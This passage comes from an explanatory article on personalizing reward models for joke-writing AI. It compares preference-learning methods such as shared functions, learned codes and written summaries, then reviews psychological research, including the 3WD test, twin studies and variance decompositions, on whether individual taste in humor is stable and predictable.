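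Bose and colleagues use choices, which carry less information than ratings. If Cara's only recorded choice is the pun over the mild joke, the best-fitting weight on the pun function is 1, and the nonsense joke's predicted score is 2. If she had carelessly clicked on the mild joke instead, the weight would be 0 and the predicted score would be 9. With ten choices, one careless click matters much less. Suppose each choice is between a different pun and a different mild joke, with the same scores as before. If she picks the pun nine times, the weight is about 0.89 and the nonsense joke's predicted score is 2.8. If she picks it eight times, the weight is about 0.77 and the predicted score is 3.6.

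A mixture can represent only some tastes. In this example, the predicted scores for the pun and the nonsense joke always add up to 11, so no weights can describe someone who would rate both 2. Adding more functions helps if enough of the original raters shared that taste. Freedman, who used this method to build the jurors described earlier, also allowed negative weights, so that the model could represent a person who dislikes what others enjoy.

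The main test used PRISM, the dataset of conversations with chatbots. Bose and colleagues learned the functions from 643 people, then fitted weights for another 643 from an average of fewer than four comparisons each. They predicted the new people's other choices with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for a shared reward model. The gain was smaller, two to six points, when people compared summaries of Reddit posts, even though each new person supplied 50 choices.

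The method can also personalize output without a separate language model for each person. Developers can train one language model for each shared function, then combine the models according to a person's weights.

### A learned code for each person

An earlier method replaces the weights with a code, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues developed it for language models and robots in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). A household robot, for example, has to learn where a particular family keeps its dishes.

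The network that produces the code, called the encoder, outputs a range of plausible codes for each person. The system draws one of them at random and gives it to the reward model along with the item. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to reduce

−log P(recorded choice, given the code) + distance from a standard range of codes

The first term favors codes that help predict the person's choices. The second keeps the person's codes close to a standard range unless their choices provide good evidence for leaving it. Like starting Cara at 0.55 and moving her weight only gradually, this protects against inferring too much from a few choices.

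The system can also use the range of codes to choose its questions. If the range still includes codes for both pun fans and nonsense fans, the system can ask the person to choose between a pun and a nonsense joke. Poddar and colleagues found that they needed fewer answers when they chose informative questions.

They also dealt with a problem that affects any personal reward model. Choices show which item a person prefers, but the size of the scores can differ greatly between people. One person's scores might run from −1 to 1 and another's from −100 to 100, and reinforcement learning would give far more weight to the second person's preferences. The researchers avoided this by converting the scores to a common, limited scale.

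Poddar and colleagues reported that their method made more accurate predictions than earlier methods on data with a few distinct types of user. Bose and colleagues later found that on PRISM it predicted new people's choices with 58.2% accuracy, worse than a shared reward model. Giving the encoder more choices from each person made little difference. The likely weakness is that the encoder has to represent every new person in terms of the people it was trained on, while the method with shared functions fits each new person's weights directly.

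### Past choices as input

A language model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. A developer can therefore give the reward model a list of someone's past choices and ask it to score a new item for that person. The model's parameters stay the same, and the developer can add each new choice to the list.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to use such lists. In each training example, the model sees several of one person's choices and has to predict another of them. Because real data is scarce, Singh and colleagues generated more than a million choices by invented people, such as a father who would rather take his children to a museum than go on a bar crawl. They also point out that a short list can reveal only a limited amount about a person, since ten two-way choices can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, types of person.

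But *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that reward models fail to use much of the preference information in their prompts. It instead proposes adjusting a temporary set of parameters to fit each user's past choices. This is closer to training a model for each person, but doesn't require a full round of training.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The simplified version averages the differences between the items a person chose and the ones they rejected, then applies a fixed conversion to predict the next choice. The paper proves that this method can give wrong probabilities for some new people, even with unlimited examples.

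But choices level off as preferences get stronger. Someone who strongly prefers puns picks them nearly every time, and so does someone who prefers them twice as strongly. Their averages are almost the same, so a conversion that is accurate for weak preferences is inaccurate for strong ones.

Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to adapt to new people, but their proof covers only this simplified model. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited and varied choices reveal how strong their preferences are, and direct fitting would recover each person's weights.

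Still, their remedy could be useful when choices are few. They add response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In their model of decision-making, the difference in value between two items is

difference in value = 1/2 × average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as +1 for one item and −1 for the other. If two people always choose the pun over the mild joke, but one takes half as long, the formula gives that person a preference twice as strong.

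They tested this on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. Adding response times to 16 past choices raised the model's accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5%. But the model already had each person's ratings of the individual foods, so it only had to learn how people weighed a food they liked against one they didn't. Response times would also be harder to interpret for jokes, since long jokes take longer to read.

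### A written summary of the person

Instead of the raw choices, a system can give the reward model a short description of the person. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their version PLUS. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads someone's past conversations or choices and writes a summary of their preferences.
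2. The reward model uses the summary to score two answers that the person has compared.
3. The summary writer receives a higher reward the more probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice.
4. The reward model also learns from the result, and the process repeats with new people and choices.

The loss is still −log P(recorded choice), but both scores now depend on the summary. Nobody has to specify what a good summary contains, because a summary is good if it helps predict what the person will choose.

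The difference was clear in an artificial dataset in which half of the users liked to talk about cats and half about dogs. Before training, one summary described the user only as liking short, factual information. After training, a summary described the user as interested in cats and not in dogs. On new users who preferred either birds or rabbits, PLUS predicted choices with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% when the reward model was given the past choices themselves. Variational preference learning reached 44.8%, no better than guessing.

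Training the summary writer mattered more than its size. In another dataset, where artificial users cared about either helpfulness or honesty, a reward model was 59.3% accurate when it used summaries from GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. Accuracy was 69.9% with summaries from a much smaller model trained alongside the reward model.

Real people were harder to predict. On PRISM, PLUS used five conversations from each person to predict their choices in a sixth. It was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a shared reward model. Bose and colleagues found a much larger gain, but the two studies used different base models and split the data differently.

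Nam and colleagues also gave the summaries to larger language models and asked them to predict people's choices. For people whose data was not used in training, the summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate both with and without them. When GPT-4o wrote answers using the summaries, a reward model picked them over GPT-4o's default answers 72% of the time. The people the summaries described did not judge the answers.

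Some of the PRISM summaries are also vague. One describes a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity", which would suit almost anyone. A joke writer would need a more specific summary, such as "enjoys puns but dislikes sarcasm".

### Data, cost and control

The table compares the methods, using the amounts of data from the main experiments. These amounts are not minimum requirements.

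| Method | Data from each person | To add a new person | Stored for each person | Can the person read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | 2,000 ratings | Train another model | A set of added parameters | No |
| Shared functions | About 4 to 50 choices | Fit a few weights | A few numbers | Only if the functions have clear meanings |
| Learned code | Several choices | Run the encoder | A longer list of numbers | No |
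| Past choices as input | 4 to 16 choices | Put the choices in the prompt | The choices | They can read and delete choices, but not see what the model infers |
| Written summary | 5 conversations | Write a summary | A short text | Yes, in principle |

Methods that need little data from a new person rely on a lot of data from other people. Bose and colleagues could work with four comparisons because hundreds of other participants had already supplied the choices used to learn the shared functions. Freedman reports a 2025 finding by Shenfeld and others that ten comparisons can be enough. A separate model for each person has to learn nearly everything from that person, but it can learn a taste that nobody else has.

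For a joke app with millions of users, the 2,000 ratings rule out a separate model for each user, however much computing is available. Shared functions take the least computing to run, because the system scores each joke once on every function and then only applies each person's weights. Putting past choices in the prompt requires no training for a new person, but the reward model has to reread the whole list every time it scores a joke. A summary is shorter, but the system must rewrite it as new choices come in.

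Gârbacea wants people to be able to inspect and correct their profiles, which favors written summaries. A person could delete "enjoys puns" or add "no jokes about illness". With shared functions, an app could offer a slider for each weight, but Freedman notes that the learned functions are not inherently interpretable. A slider would be useful only if someone first worked out what its function measures.

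Even a readable summary may not give people real control over the reward model. PLUS trains the summary writer to help the reward model predict choices, not to describe the person accurately. If someone corrects their summary, the reward model might ignore the change or respond in a way they didn't intend. Nam and colleagues suggested letting people edit their summaries but did not test the idea.

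They also tested a simpler method, a reward model that used PRISM participants' survey answers about how much they valued qualities such as creativity, factual accuracy and safety. It was 62.6% accurate, almost the same as one that used the learned summaries. The survey asked about chatbots in general, so it doesn't show that people can describe their own sense of humor. But if they can, a few direct questions might be a quick way to start a profile before the system has any choices to learn from.

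## Whether disagreement about humor is stable taste or noise

A personal reward model can only learn preferences that last. If someone picks a pun today because of a passing mood, a model trained on that choice will give them puns they don't want next week, and a shared score would have suited them better. Knowing how much of the disagreement over jokes would recur if the same people judged the same jokes again therefore helps in choosing between the two kinds of model.

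Psychologists have studied this for decades, often with the 3WD, a test that Willibald Ruch published in 1983. The name stands for *3 Witz-Dimensionen*, German for "three dimensions of jokes".

### Three kinds of joke

In *Sensation Seeking, General Aesthetic Preferences, and Humor Appreciation as Predictors of Liking*, Ruch and Malcherek (2009) explain that Ruch based his categories of jokes on people's ratings. They report that in a 1981 study, 110 adults rated 48 jokes on five criteria, and Ruch used factor analysis to look for patterns in the ratings.

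In its simplest form, factor analysis starts from correlations between ratings of different jokes. Two jokes are positively correlated if people who enjoy one more than other people do also tend to enjoy the second more. The method then estimates a few underlying preferences, called factors, that could produce these correlations. Each joke gets a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly that preference affects its ratings. When the factors are uncorrelated, two jokes with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 on one factor and zero on all others should have ratings that correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To interpret a factor, the researcher reads the jokes with high loadings on it and works out what they have in common.

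Careless answers can't produce a factor, because a slip in rating one joke is unrelated to a slip in rating the next. A good mood raises all of a person's ratings, so it can produce a factor, but it would tend to produce one for all jokes rather than several.

Ruch's analyses produced three factors. Some jokes in *Humor comprehension and appreciation* (Heintz, Forabosco and colleagues, 2023) illustrate these factors, although those researchers did not sort their jokes this way.

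In incongruity-resolution humor, the punch line is surprising but makes sense once you see the point. In one such joke, two thieves are leaving prison. One asks, "Shall we take something?" and the other replies, "From whom?" In Italian, the question can be an invitation to have a coffee, and the reply makes sense once you notice that it can also be a suggestion to steal. Below, "resolved jokes" means jokes of this kind.

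Nonsense humor only seems to make sense. In one joke, someone calls a friend in from the rain, and the friend refuses because it is raining outside too. The answer sounds like a reason but doesn't work as one, and the joke is still absurd after you have understood it.

Sexual humor is the only category defined by its subject. In one of the Italian jokes, a husband making love to his cold wife asks if he has hurt her, because she moved for a moment. The categories overlap, since this joke also has a resolution and some sexual jokes are nonsense. Ruch's original collection covered other subjects, including aggression, but only sex formed its own factor.

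Heintz (2020), in *Separating Content and Structure in Humor Appreciation*, tested a model that allows for this overlap by treating a person's rating of a joke as the result of both its subject (sexual or aggressive) and its structure (resolved or nonsense). The model fit 225 people's ratings of 50 jokes and cartoons better than the alternatives did. Men and women responded differently to the subjects but not to the structures.

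The factors are scales, not types of people, so someone can enjoy both resolved jokes and nonsense, or neither.

### Funny and unpleasant at the same time

The final version of the 3WD has 35 jokes and cartoons, the first five of which are an unscored warm-up. People rate each one on two seven-point scales, one for how funny it is and one for how aversive it is, meaning how much it offends, bores or embarrasses them. The test gives six scores, one for funniness and one for aversiveness for each of the three kinds of joke.

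Ruch kept the two scales separate because factor analysis of people's reactions also produced two factors. Positive judgments such as "witty" and "original" went together, and so did negative ones, but the positive judgments were largely unrelated to the negative ones. Someone can find a joke unfunny without being bothered by it, or laugh at it even though they dislike its subject. People also tend to show the facial expression of real enjoyment at jokes they rate as very funny, so the funniness ratings have some support from outside the questionnaire.

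A choice between two jokes combines amusement and embarrassment into one answer, which could make a person look inconsistent. Suppose Ana finds a sexual joke very funny but a little embarrassing, and a pun mildly funny and not embarrassing at all. She might choose the sexual joke at home and the pun at work, even though her reactions to each joke haven't changed. A reward model trained only on her choices would treat the switch as error.

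Aversiveness ratings also seem to depend less on the kind of joke than funniness ratings do. According to Ruch and Malcherek, people who find one kind of joke unpleasant often find the others unpleasant too, whereas funniness ratings are less correlated across kinds. People who are anxious or easily hurt find all three kinds more unpleasant.

### How stable the scores are

The International Society for Humor Studies, in *3 Witz-Dimensionen Humor Test (3WD)*, lists three kinds of reliability for the test:

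| Comparison | Range | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Between jokes within a scale (internal consistency) | 0.67 to 0.93 | Mostly above 0.80 |
| Between two versions of the test | 0.67 to 0.93 | Median 0.86 |
| Between two occasions (retest reliability) | 0.54 to 0.85 | Median 0.73 |

A retest reliability of 0.73 is fairly high. If scores follow a bell curve, then whichever of two random people scores higher on the first test will also score higher on the retest about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the least stable scale, with a reliability of 0.54, the figure is 68%.

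The gap between 0.86 and 0.73 suggests that something affects the ratings of a whole set of jokes on one day and not on another. Mood is an obvious candidate, but tastes may also have changed between the two tests.

Jokes are hard to retest because a punch line can surprise someone only once. Hofmann and Ruch (2017), in *Humorous TV ads and the 3WD*, found that participants who had already seen a funny television ad did not rate it significantly differently from those who hadn't, for the 31 ads that allowed a comparison. This is only weak evidence that seeing an ad before doesn't change its rating, since it compares different people and the groups may have been small.

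These reliabilities also include something a reward model can't use. A person who enjoys all humor gets high funniness scores for all three kinds of joke, and that general enjoyment is a rater effect. To choose between a nonsense joke and a resolved one, a system needs to know which kind the person likes more. Ruch measures this by subtracting the funniness score for resolved jokes from the score for nonsense. The reliability of such a difference is lower than that of the scores themselves. If both scores vary equally,

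reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

With a retest reliability of 0.73 and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between the two scores, the reliability of their difference is about 0.61. If the correlation were 0.5, it would be 0.46. Subtracting removes stable general enjoyment but keeps the error in both scores.

### Links to personality

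If people's scores were only noise, they would not correlate with anything else about them. They do, but the correlations are small.

Ruch and Malcherek attribute the links to how people feel about uncertainty. A resolved joke creates a puzzle and then solves it, while nonsense leaves part of the puzzle unsolved. People who prefer clear and familiar things should therefore like resolved jokes, and people who seek out strange or ambiguous things should like nonsense.

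Conservatism is the strongest predictor of liking resolved jokes, and several studies in different countries found that conservatives rate these jokes funnier than liberals do. People who like resolved jokes also tend to prefer simple drawings and realistic paintings. People who like nonsense tend to prefer complex drawings and fantastic paintings such as Salvador Dalí's. People who like nonsense also tend to score higher on experience seeking, the part of sensation seeking that involves looking for new experiences through art, travel, music and an unconventional way of life. The correlations for nonsense are lower than those for resolved jokes.

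Hofmann and Ruch tested 134 adults. The table shows correlations, adjusted for age and gender, between funniness ratings and two traits. Psychoticism is Hans Eysenck's name for a trait that includes tough-mindedness and nonconformity.

| Material | Psychoticism | Sensation seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved jokes | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Resolved TV ads | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Nonsense jokes | −0.15 | −0.10 |
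| Nonsense TV ads | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Sensation seekers enjoyed resolved jokes and ads less, as earlier studies had found. But the expected positive link between sensation seeking and enjoyment of nonsense did not appear. This doesn't refute the theory, because the correlations use the total score for sensation seeking, while the theory mainly concerns experience seeking.

A correlation of −0.22 has little practical use. If you guessed that the greater sensation seeker of two people liked resolved jokes less, you would be right about 57% of the time. A personality questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what someone finds funny.

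Ruch and Malcherek list age among the predictors of liking resolved jokes. In their study of 110 Germans aged 19 to 77, older people tended to like highly grotesque texts less (a correlation of −0.20). But comparing people of different ages at one time can't show that anyone's taste changes, because a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old also grew up with different comedy. If individual taste drifts over decades, a personal reward model could give recent choices more weight.

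### From jokes to advertisements and stories

A taste in humor is more useful to a reward model if it extends to material the person hasn't seen. Hofmann and Ruch used television ads to test whether it does. They recorded German, Swiss and Austrian channels, had five humor experts rate how much resolved, nonsense and sexual humor each funny ad contained, and chose 33 ads. Participants completed the 3WD at home and later rated the ads in a laboratory, so one day's mood could not easily explain a match between the two.

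The table shows how people's funniness ratings for each kind of joke correlated with their ratings for each kind of ad.

| | Resolved jokes | Nonsense jokes | Sexual jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved ads | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Nonsense ads | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Sexual ads | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

All nine correlations are positive, so people who enjoyed the jokes also tended to enjoy the ads. The correlations average 0.47 for matching kinds of humor and 0.33 for different kinds. This suggests that much of what carried over from jokes to ads was a general enjoyment of humor, and that taste for a particular kind contributed less. Matching the kind of humor made even less difference for aversiveness, where the correlations average 0.44 for matching kinds and 0.38 for different ones.

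Results were weakest for nonsense humor. Liking nonsense jokes correlated more strongly with liking resolved ads (0.42) than with liking nonsense ads (0.32). One reason is that the nonsense score for ads came from only two ads and had an internal consistency of just 0.52. If both measures had been perfectly reliable, the correlation of 0.32 might have been about 0.5.

Hofmann and Ruch also ran a factor analysis on the ads and the 3WD scores together and concluded that the three kinds of humor appear in ads too, but their loadings don't support this well. None of the 13 ads listed as wholly or partly nonsense had a loading that reached 0.3 on the factor they labeled nonsense. A Pepsi ad that the experts had rated as clearly resolved had the highest loading on that factor. None of the nine ads listed as wholly or partly sexual had a loading above 0.15 on the sexual factor. The correlations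 between scores are better evidence that taste carries over, because they use the experts' categories instead of factor names chosen after the analysis.

Ruch and Malcherek found a clearer link between nonsense and literature. They gave 110 participants, most of whom read a lot, 18 short excerpts from writers such as Woody Allen and Heinrich von Kleist. Twelve judges had helped sort the excerpts by how grotesque they were, meaning how far they distorted reality in strange, frightening or ridiculous ways. The table shows correlations with how much participants liked the excerpts.

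| Humor score | Slightly grotesque | Moderately grotesque | Highly grotesque | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense jokes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Resolved jokes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Nonsense minus resolved | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The correlation between nonsense jokes and grotesque texts was 0.51, while the highest that Ruch and Malcherek found for a personality trait was 0.31, for experience seeking. How someone rates strange jokes is therefore a better guide to whether they will like a strange story than their personality is.

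In the last row, subtracting one humor score from the other removes general enjoyment, and the correlation for all texts falls to 0.21. Part of the fall occurs because the difference is less reliable, but the fall again suggests that general enjoyment makes taste look more specific than it is. The remaining pattern fits the theory, since a preference for nonsense is almost uncorrelated with liking the mildest texts and more correlated with liking the strangest ones. Participants seem to have completed everything in one booklet, so their mood at the time could have raised the correlations in the first two rows.

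### What twins have in common

Twin studies are designed to find the causes of taste, but they also provide evidence that taste is stable. If funniness ratings were pure noise, twins' ratings would be no more alike than strangers' ratings.

Researchers usually compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, that suggests a genetic influence. If both kinds of twin are equally alike, their shared upbringing is a more likely cause of the similarity. Any difference between identical twins who grew up together must come from their separate experiences or from measurement error.

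*A Twin Study on Humor Appreciation* gave the 3WD humor test to 135 identical and 60 fraternal twin pairs. Genes had a moderate effect on how funny people found sexual content, after adjusting for joke structure. The other funniness scores seemed to depend entirely on the environment. Environmental effects also dominated for aversiveness, although the twins' correlations hinted at some genetic influence.

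Greengross, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Heritability of Humor Production Ability*, summarize earlier research as showing low heritability for humor appreciation, with genetic differences accounting for 15% to 28% of the variation between people. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 3WD study, which was too small to detect such an effect reliably. A simple estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. With 135 and 60 pairs, respectively, the standard error of that estimate would be roughly 0.3, which is larger than the effect.

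In *Happy families*, Cherkas, Hochberg and colleagues asked 127 pairs of female twins to rate five *Far Side* cartoons from 0 to 10. The ratings correlated within pairs for every cartoon, about as strongly for fraternal twins as for identical ones. This suggests that even a rating of a single cartoon isn't all error, but the correlation could come from a shared habit of giving high or low ratings rather than a shared sense of humor.

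Taste can be stable even if its heritability is low. A person's native language, for example, depends on where they grew up rather than on their genes, yet it usually lasts for life. For reward modeling, it matters only whether a preference lasts, not where it came from.

### Differences between countries

People in two countries can differ in how much they enjoy a kind of joke without differing in which jokes go together. Suppose Italians rated every sexual joke one point higher than Germans did, but in both countries people who liked one sexual joke tended to like the others. The average ratings would differ, but the structure of taste would be the same. The structure would differ if jokes that went together in Germany split into separate groups in Italy, where liking the jokes in one group didn't predict liking those in another.

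If only the averages differ between two countries, a developer can use the same shared reward functions in both and give new users in each country different starting weights. If the structure differs, functions learned in one country may not describe people in the other.

The evidence mostly favors a structure of humor that is common across countries. Ruch's factors first appeared in Austrian and German data. When researchers translated the jokes into languages including English, French, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, the two structural factors appeared consistently. *Cross-national comparison of humor categories* (Ruch, Ott and colleagues, 1991) compared France and Germany in more detail and examined whether the categories of joke and their links to personality were the same in both countries.

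Those links have appeared in several countries. Ruch and Malcherek report that people in Austria, Germany, Italy and Spain who scored high on experience seeking found nonsense funnier. In *Humor appreciation and sensation seeking*, Carretero-Dios and Ruch studied 434 people in Spain and Germany using two humor tests and two sensation-seeking questionnaires. In both countries, people who sought new experiences liked resolved jokes less and nonsense more. The pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of one test.

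They also linked a different part of sensation seeking to the subject of a joke. People who sought intense or uninhibited experiences gave higher funniness ratings to sexual jokes, black humor and jokes that insult men or women. These correlations rose when the researchers removed the effect of the jokes' structure. This is another reason to separate subject from structure, since a person who seems to dislike sexual jokes may only dislike the predictable way most of them end.

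These studies can only compare jokes that still work after translation, which probably leaves out the humor that differs most between countries. A common structure in these studies therefore doesn't mean that all humor works across countries.

### Not getting the joke

One of the jokes Heintz and colleagues used is about which city spiders love most. The answer is Moscow, because its Italian name, *Mosca*, also means "fly". The pun is lost in English, so a low rating from an English speaker would not show whether they like puns.

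The same can happen within one country. In another of the jokes, a bartender asks Descartes if he would like another drink. Descartes replies "I don't think…" and disappears. Someone who has never heard "I think, therefore I am" will probably rate the joke low today and again next month. By retest reliability, this would count as stable taste. A personal reward model would be correct if it predicted a low rating for that joke, but wrong if it generalized this to a dislike of clever jokes.

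Heintz and colleagues had 238 Italian adults rate 20 jokes, and first tested some of the adults on their understanding. People who understood a joke better tended to find it funnier. The relationship was weaker when the researchers averaged over jokes, so understanding may matter more for particular jokes than for a person's overall enjoyment.

The people who took the comprehension test first gave lower funniness ratings than those who only rated the jokes. Having to work out why a joke is funny seems to spoil it, so developers who check whether raters understood a joke can change the raters' opinion of it. Asking after the rating would avoid that problem for that joke, but raters might start analyzing the jokes that follow. Letting raters mark that they did not get a joke, as the HaHackathon competition did, is less intrusive. But the competition counted those answers as 0, so part of the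 disagreement in its dataset came from jokes that some people did not understand.

### The joke, the person and the match

The 3WD studies show that some lasting differences exist, but not how large they are compared with differences in the quality of jokes. *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* (Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg, 2022) addressed this in five preregistered studies, with samples of 118 to 54,905 people. The participants, who included students, website visitors and workers from online platforms, rated funny words, written jokes, memes or videos.

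Rosenbusch and colleagues divided the variation in ratings into effects of the joke, the person, and the interaction between them, or how well the joke matched the person. The interaction accounted for the most variation, followed by the person and then the joke. The sizes of the three effects varied noticeably between kinds of material.

Rosenbusch's *Why do people laugh?* illustrates this with ratings of 10. If one person gave a joke a 10, the probability that another random person gave it a 10 was 0.11. If a person gave one joke a 10, the probability that they gave another random joke a 10 was 0.41. A top rating was therefore easier to predict from the rater than from the joke.

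Rosenbusch concludes that "you should know your audience rather than trying to find the best joke". This is sensible advice for a comedian, who can look for an audience that laughs easily, but a joke-writing model can't choose its users. The probability of 0.41 largely reflects how generously people rate, which doesn't help the model choose between two jokes for one user. The joke effect and the match between joke and user do help, and in these studies the match was larger, as it was for abstract art.

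The match between particular people and particular jokes is the best evidence for personal reward models for humor. But when people rate each joke only once, the measured match includes error, so its size is only an upper limit on private taste.

### How much of the match could be error

A temporary influence such as mood can shift all of a person's ratings together without changing which joke the person prefers. In *A Complexity Science Account of Humor*, people who were in a better mood beforehand gave higher average ratings, with a correlation of about 0.34.

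Other influences affect one joke at a time. In an experiment in *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, people rated jokes as funnier when laughter followed them than when neutral feedback did. If laughter follows only the pun, a person who normally prefers the dark joke may rate the pun higher. This effect becomes part of the interaction between person and joke, where it looks the same as private taste.

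In *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, single ratings had a retest correlation of 0.49 when people rated the same jokes twice. If that figure applies to all ratings taken together, roughly half of their variance is error.

Suppose a study has everyone rate each joke once and attributes 10% of the variance to the jokes, 20% to the people and 70% to the match between person and joke. These shares are invented, but they follow the order Rosenbusch and colleagues found. If the retest correlation is 0.49, then 49% of the variance is stable. The jokes and the people account for 30 percentage points of that, which leaves 19 for lasting matches.

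| Part of the rating | One rating per joke | After accounting for retest |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 10% | 10% |
| Person | 20% | 20% |
| Match | 70%, including error | 19% |
| Error | Not separated | 51% |

In this example, almost three-quarters of the apparent match is error, so a developer who treated the full 70% as lasting private taste would expect far too much from personalization. But lasting private taste, at 19%, is still almost twice the joke effect. Removing the error would lower the beholder index bi₁, which measures how much of taste is private, from 0.88 to 0.66.

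Under the beholder index formula given earlier, a perfect shared score would pick the joke a person lastingly prefers about 70% of the time. Counting the error as taste would have lowered that figure to 62%. Separating error from taste therefore helps the case for a shared score, but even a perfect one would still be wrong about 30% of the time.

If the jokes instead accounted for 15% of the variance and the people for 30%, a retest correlation of 0.49 would leave only 4% for the interaction between person and joke, and a shared score would be nearly as good as a personal one. The case for personalizing jokes therefore depends on measuring all the shares in the same group of people with the same jokes, as well as on the interaction being the largest share.

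### Stable scores from unstable ratings

The 3WD's median retest correlation of 0.73 is higher than the 0.49 for single ratings because a 3WD score adds up the ratings of many jokes. Combining ratings in this way can make one person's opinion of a kind of joke reliable, just as averaging across people makes a crowd's opinion of one joke reliable.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If n jokes of the same kind have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their combined score is

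reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Assume an average correlation of 0.15, which is so low that someone's rating of one nonsense joke reveals very little about their rating of the next. For 20 jokes,

reliability = 20 × 0.15 / (1 + 19 × 0.15) = 3 / 3.85 ≈ 0.78

| Number of jokes | Reliability of the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.88 |

This is because a taste for nonsense affects all 20 ratings in the same direction, while passing influences and reactions to particular jokes raise some ratings and lower others. When the ratings are combined, the mixed effects mostly cancel out, but the effect of the taste remains.

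The assumed average correlation of 0.15 is probably too low for the 3WD itself. Its funniness scales had internal consistencies of 0.80 for nonsense and 0.89 for the other two. If the 30 scored jokes are divided equally among the three scales, the formula implies average correlations of about 0.29 for nonsense and 0.45 for the others. Correlations this high are unsurprising because Ruch picked jokes whose ratings tended to go together. A random collection of jokes from the internet would be more mixed.

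These correlations also reflect people's general enjoyment of humor, which raises or lowers all their ratings. So the 20 ratings in the example would measure how much someone enjoys nonsense with a reliability of 0.78, but would be a weaker measure of whether they prefer it to other humor. To learn that preference, a system also needs their ratings of other kinds of joke, or their choices between kinds.

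Together, the two correlations divide the variation between people's ratings of a joke into three parts. If, across people, ratings of different nonsense jokes correlate at 0.15 and ratings of the same joke on two occasions correlate at 0.49, then about 15% of the variation comes from how much people enjoy that kind of joke, including their general enjoyment of humor. Another 34% comes from lasting reactions to that particular joke, and the remaining 51% is error.

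A personal reward model can't capture the 34% with a score for how much a person likes nonsense, however many nonsense jokes the person has rated. With the assumed correlation of 0.15, a score from 20 jokes would correlate with the person's rating of a new joke of the same kind at only about 0.34, and more jokes could not raise that above 0.39. To do better, a reward model has to find finer patterns than Ruch's three kinds, such as a fondness for jokes about philosophers or for very short ones. Some of those lasting reactions may have no pattern. If a person loves a joke because a friend used to tell it, a model can't predict that from their other ratings.

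## How well one person's taste can be predicted

A lasting preference helps a reward model only if the model can learn it from the data a person is willing to give. Researchers test this by collecting many ratings from each person, hiding some, and checking how well a model predicts the hidden ones from the rest.

### Questionnaires and past ratings

Rosenbusch and Visser report two such tests on jokes in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*. In the first, 5,473 users of a polling app in Germany, Britain and the United States answered questions about their personality, morals and attitudes. Two days later they reported their mood, rated ten jokes from 1 to 7, and labelled each one a "good joke" or a "bad joke". Half the jokes were text and half were pictures. The second test repeated this with 5,502 other people and ten new jokes.

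The researchers made predictions with boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 30, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows how often the predictions matched people's "good" or "bad" verdicts on jokes held back for testing. "Past ratings" means the average rating other people gave the joke and the average rating this person gave the other nine.

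| Basis of the prediction | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "good joke" | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| Questionnaires | 64.2% | 73.7% |
| Past ratings | 68.7% | 66.8% |
| Both | 70.5% | 76.0% |

In the first study, adding all the questionnaires to two simple averages raised accuracy by less than two points. The personality scores did correlate with the ratings, mostly in the directions earlier research had found. For example, cheerful people liked the jokes more, and agreeable people disliked some of the aggressive ones. But the correlations were weak, and a trait that raises all of a person's ratings adds little to a model's predictions once the model has the average of those ratings.

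Narrower questions sometimes predicted taste better. For example, people who said they liked cheesy pickup lines tended to enjoy a joke built on one. But these questions didn't work consistently, and an app would need a new one for almost every joke topic.

The questionnaires did much better in the second study because Rosenbusch and Visser had added three questions about each joke: whether the person understood it, whether it seemed aggressive, and whether it seemed friendly. Unlike a personality score, one person's answers can differ from joke to joke. But people answered with the joke in front of them, so a system deciding whether to show someone a joke doesn't have these answers yet. Amusement may also have influenced the answers, since a joke probably seems friendlier to someone who has just laughed at it.

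### Generosity is easy to predict

Predicting whether someone will like a joke is a different task from predicting which of two jokes they will like more. Suppose Ana calls nine out of ten jokes good and Ben calls one of them good. A model that always predicts "good" for Ana and "bad" for Ben is right 90% of the time, but it can't identify the joke Ana disliked or the one Ben liked.

A person's average rating of other jokes was among the most useful predictors in both studies, but it measures how generously they rate. That generosity affects their ratings of any two jokes equally, so it doesn't help predict which one they prefer. That leaves only each joke's popularity with other people, which a shared reward model already captures. The 68.7% and 66.8% for past ratings are therefore not evidence that a model can learn anybody's private taste. In the second study, answers to the three questions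 about each joke could reveal private taste, but people could answer them only after reading the joke.

### A ceiling that is higher than it looks

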